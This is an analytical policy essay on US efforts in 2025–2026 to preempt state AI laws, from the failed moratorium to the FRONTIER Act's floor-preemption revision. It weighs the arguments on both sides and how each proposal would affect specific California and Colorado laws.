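Most opponents focused on this lack of a replacement. Brad Carson, president of the AI safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Accounting Today that freezing state laws "without a serious replacement is a political nonstarter". The 17 Republican governors objected that Congress would "strip the right of any state to regulate this technology in any way", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. That collection of statements also included objections from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups. In a letter organized by Demand Progress (2025), more than 140 civil society groups told senators that Americans deserved both federal protections and states able to act when AI causes harm.

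In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, Alvarez (2025) of the Center for American Progress used the failed moratorium to warn against later attempts. She objected to preemption as well as temporary pauses.

Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser opposed the moratorium, though he shared many of the industry's concerns about state AI laws. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, he agreed that state action risked "a patchwork quilt of obligations" and criticized the costs his own state's law imposed on employers that use AI in hiring. He would have accepted preemption if Congress passed strong protections and let state attorneys general enforce them, but he thought a broad moratorium without a federal framework would make the existing risks worse.

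Supporters replied that the moratorium would leave important protections in place. Michael Richards of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that states could still enforce their consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws. A law firm similarly wrote in *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* (2025) that the House text did not appear to affect laws that treat AI and other systems alike. For example, if a lender's software rejected applicants because of their race, the state could still sue under the law that applies to a human loan officer.

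This answers the claim that the moratorium would have left people with no protection, but general laws do not cover everything. A state could not have required companies to test hiring software for bias before using it, unless it required the same of hiring methods without AI. It also could not have made employers tell applicants that software had scored them, and applicants who do not know this may never suspect discrimination.

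The boundary between general laws and AI laws was also uncertain. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* noted that judges, scholars and dictionaries define "regulation" differently, and concluded only that the moratorium would at least cover laws setting specific standards for AI. California's privacy law, for example, applies to businesses whether or not they use AI, but it also directs the California Privacy Protection Agency to write rules on automated decisions. The law's general provisions would probably have survived, but the rules on automated decisions might not have. In *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), the agency joined other state privacy enforcers in opposing the Senate text.

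The Cruz–Blackburn compromise would also have left courts to decide how much burden on AI is "undue or disproportionate", probably one state law at a time. During those lawsuits, a small company would have had to guess which laws it still needed to follow, although supporters had promised that the moratorium would spare it that kind of uncertainty.

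## Calls for a national AI framework since late 2025

The campaign for preemption continued after the 99–1 vote. In November 2025, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, in a post quoted by Jung (2026) in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. House Republicans tried to put a moratorium into the annual defense bill at the end of 2025 and failed, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. An executive order followed in December 2025, then a White House legislative framework in March 2026 and a bipartisan House draft in June 2026.

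No plan from Chamber of Progress for a national framework is readily available, nor is any statement from it in the past year on these proposals or on the bill that grew out of the third. It may have backed or opposed any of them in a letter or joint statement.

### What the group has asked Congress for

Chamber of Progress asked Congress for one AI law in 2024, the CREATE AI Act. It supported the bill in a submission for a House Science Committee hearing that February (Chamber of Progress, 2024). The bill would establish a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power for academics and some small businesses. Biden's 2023 executive order had called for a pilot version. The bill would not displace any state law, and it leaves little for a regulator to enforce because it mainly provides a public service.

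The group's case for the bill was well suited to Democrats. It argued that only a handful of companies could afford to build competitive models, and that the shared resource would promote "the equitable distribution of AI opportunity". It also told the committee that China, India and European countries were investing heavily in AI. The bill required very little of the large developers that fund the group.

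Five months later, Chamber of Progress (2024) sent the Justice Department comments on competition in AI, warning that "overly stringent regulations stifle innovation" by creating high barriers. Strict federal rules could create the same barriers as strict state ones, so the comments aren't evidence that the group wanted Congress to take over from the states.

A proposal for a national framework has to specify which state laws Congress would displace and who would enforce the federal rules. The group's 2024 submissions and its announcement of the letter against SB 1047 address neither question. The three proposals resolved these questions in different ways.

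### The December 2025 order

Trump signed the executive order on December 11, 2025. VanDruff and Gorecki (2025) pointed out in *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* that the order does not itself preempt state law. Trump relied on lawsuits and money instead.

He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The two main arguments the order suggests are that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal rules preempt it. Both are difficult to win because Congress has passed few AI rules that a state law could conflict with, and the Supreme Court rejected a similar commerce argument from pork producers in 2023. They had challenged a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, which mostly affects farms in other states.

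The order criticizes Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination by name. The White House argued that the law might force models to give false answers in order to avoid unequal results for different groups.

Under Trump's order, states with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to non-deployment funds from BEAD, the federal broadband program. These funds are the money left over after a state has paid for its broadband networks. Cruz had tried to have Congress enact a similar condition in the budget bill. Trump was adding one to money that Congress had already approved, so a state could argue that he had no authority to do so. EPIC has contested every federal move toward preemption since the order and maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

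Finally, Trump asked his advisers to recommend legislation for a uniform federal policy. He told them not to propose overriding state laws on child safety or on a state government's own use of AI. *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States* (Hayes, Schenck and colleagues, 2025) also identifies these two areas as protected.

### The March 2026 framework

The White House published those recommendations on March 20, 2026. They created no legal duties, as Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) explained, but they gave Congress an outline for a bill.

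The White House wanted a "minimally burdensome national standard". In wording quoted by Law360, it asked Congress to override state laws that "govern areas better suited to the federal government" or conflict with the national strategy for "global AI dominance". The second test is very broad, because almost any rule that delays American developers or raises their expenses could arguably slow the country's progress toward dominance.

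The White House told Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, which would leave enforcement to existing agencies. Congress would therefore displace many state rules and add comparatively few federal ones.

Democrats, including moderates, were reluctant to support the proposal. Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey welcomed its provisions on child safety and energy costs, but in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Framework* (2026), he called it "a half-measure" that broadly blocked state laws and lacked key consumer protections. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported that lawmakers from states with strong AI laws also objected, while technology companies and venture capitalists praised it.

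### The June 2026 draft

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them. Unlike the moratorium, the draft combined preemption with substantial federal rules.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the draft's main requirements. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework would also have to cover the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make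 up a trained model) and the danger that a model could evade human oversight inside the company. Violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

The draft also had provisions aimed at workers. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion piece in favor of the draft, said it would bring better federal data on AI's effect on jobs and more disclosure when AI is a substantial factor in mass layoffs.

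In return, for three years states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still regulate how people and companies use AI. For example, a state could not require a developer to test a model before releasing it (Insurance Journal, 2026), but it could set rules for a hospital that uses the model.

### Two state laws under the draft

California's AB 2013, a law on AI development, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material. A document from Trahan's office listed AB 2013 among the laws that the draft would preempt. If Congress passed the draft, California could not enforce AB 2013 for three years, and developers could take their summaries down. The federal safety framework would be a poor substitute because it is about catastrophic risk. Authors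 would lose a source of information about whether a developer had trained on their books.

Under Colorado's 2024 law as originally passed, an employer that uses software to reject job applicants must take care to prevent discrimination, assess the software's effects, tell applicants that it is using AI, and give rejected applicants a chance to appeal. These rules all govern the use of AI, so the June draft would leave them in place.

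But the Colorado law also requires the company that makes the hiring software to take reasonable care against discrimination and to give employers documents about the software's training data and known risks. The company could argue that the draft preempts these duties because they regulate development. Colorado could reply that the draft covers only laws about AI models, while the hiring software is a product built on one. If the company won, the employer would still have to assess the software but might not get the information it needs to do so.

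States could also try to regulate development indirectly. A state might forbid employers from using hiring software that its developer has not tested for bias. The rule would formally apply to employers, but developers would have to run the tests to sell there. The draft's division between development and use is clear for laws like AB 2013, but courts would have to decide many less clear cases.

### The objection that the draft displaces too much

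The American Civil Liberties Union warned that the draft could block state rules on privacy, discrimination and AI safety (ACLU). Its concern about discrimination is justified for duties on developers, like those in Colorado's law, but much less so for duties on employers.

Other critics focused on frontier models. California, New York and Illinois had passed safety laws for frontier model developers, and Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" these laws. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who had also opposed the moratorium, told Roll Call that this would turn the current minimum requirements into a federal maximum and stop states from responding to new harms. His organization ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to change course.

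Trahan's office replied that such standards "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level", and that state attorneys general would still enforce them. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* found that the three state laws cap total liability at $1 million to $3 million, while the federal draft allowed up to $1 million per violation per day, or up to $30 million for a single violation lasting 30 days.

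This is a good answer to Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, who told the Washington Examiner that the draft traded away state protections "for nothing in return" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). It is a weaker answer to Carson, because higher penalties do not help if the federal rules fail to cover a new danger, and states could not pass a development law to deal with it until the three years ended.

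Many Democratic allies rejected the draft. The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the flight attendants' union gave it a "hard no". Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) announced a letter from unions, consumer advocates and other groups. House Democrats' AI commission declined to support the draft and said it did not "meet the enormity of the moment" (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026)).

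The disagreement divided the moderate Democrats whom Chamber of Progress tries to reach. Representative Scott Peters of California, one of the draft's sponsors, and Gottheimer both belong to the New Democrat Coalition. A moderate Democrat could therefore support federal AI rules but reject a particular preemption clause.

### The objection that it displaces too little

The draft also fell short of the single standard Trump had demanded. A company that hires in all 50 states could still face 50 sets of rules for its hiring software, and after three years the states could regulate AI development again.

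In November 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government roughly $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue due to faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Even if those assumptions are right, the June draft might produce only a fraction of the savings, since laws on use are the ones that apply to ordinary businesses adopting AI.

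Jung, of the free-market group TechFreedom, defended the narrower approach on practical grounds, arguing that preemption will require a bipartisan compromise and that a broader clause would make Democratic votes harder to get. There is also a principled reason to treat development differently from hiring. A developer usually trains a model once and sells it nationwide, so conflicting state rules for training are hard to follow, whereas hiring takes place in a particular state, under employment laws that states have enforced for decades.

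Some in the policy world thought the draft struck roughly the right balance. Michelle Lopes Maldonado of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called it "one of the most serious federal attempts yet" at a coherent national framework (*The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, 2026). She praised the draft's independent audits as well as its federal standard.

### The FRONTIER Act and the move to a floor

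On July 23, the same six sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill they had developed from the June draft. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest of these developers would have to be assessed by licensed outside organizations. The commerce secretary could order a developer to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50.

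The preemption clause was narrower too. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States would keep their authority to protect consumers and minors. AB 2013 would probably survive this version, because it is an existing law about training data and does not require developers to report on risk. Colorado's rules for employers would be even more likely to survive.

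Trahan then proposed a larger change. On November 19, she released a summary of a revised bill that would turn the clause into "floor preemption", which would leave stronger state laws in force, Broadband Breakfast reported. She had not released the full text by late November.

A floor would meet Carson's main objection, but it would leave companies with less uniform rules. If Congress required developers to report a serious safety incident within 10 days, that deadline would override a state's 15-day deadline, but a state could keep a three-day deadline. Courts would need a way to decide which law is "more protective" when a state has a shorter deadline but covers fewer incidents.

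States have meanwhile continued to pass AI laws. In 2026, Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, signed a broad AI law that CCIA had asked him to veto.

The FRONTIER Act has little time left to pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If it does not pass by then, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action since the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Democrats will control the House in the next Congress. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said after the June draft that the party's AI commission would propose its own framework by the end of 2026, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*.
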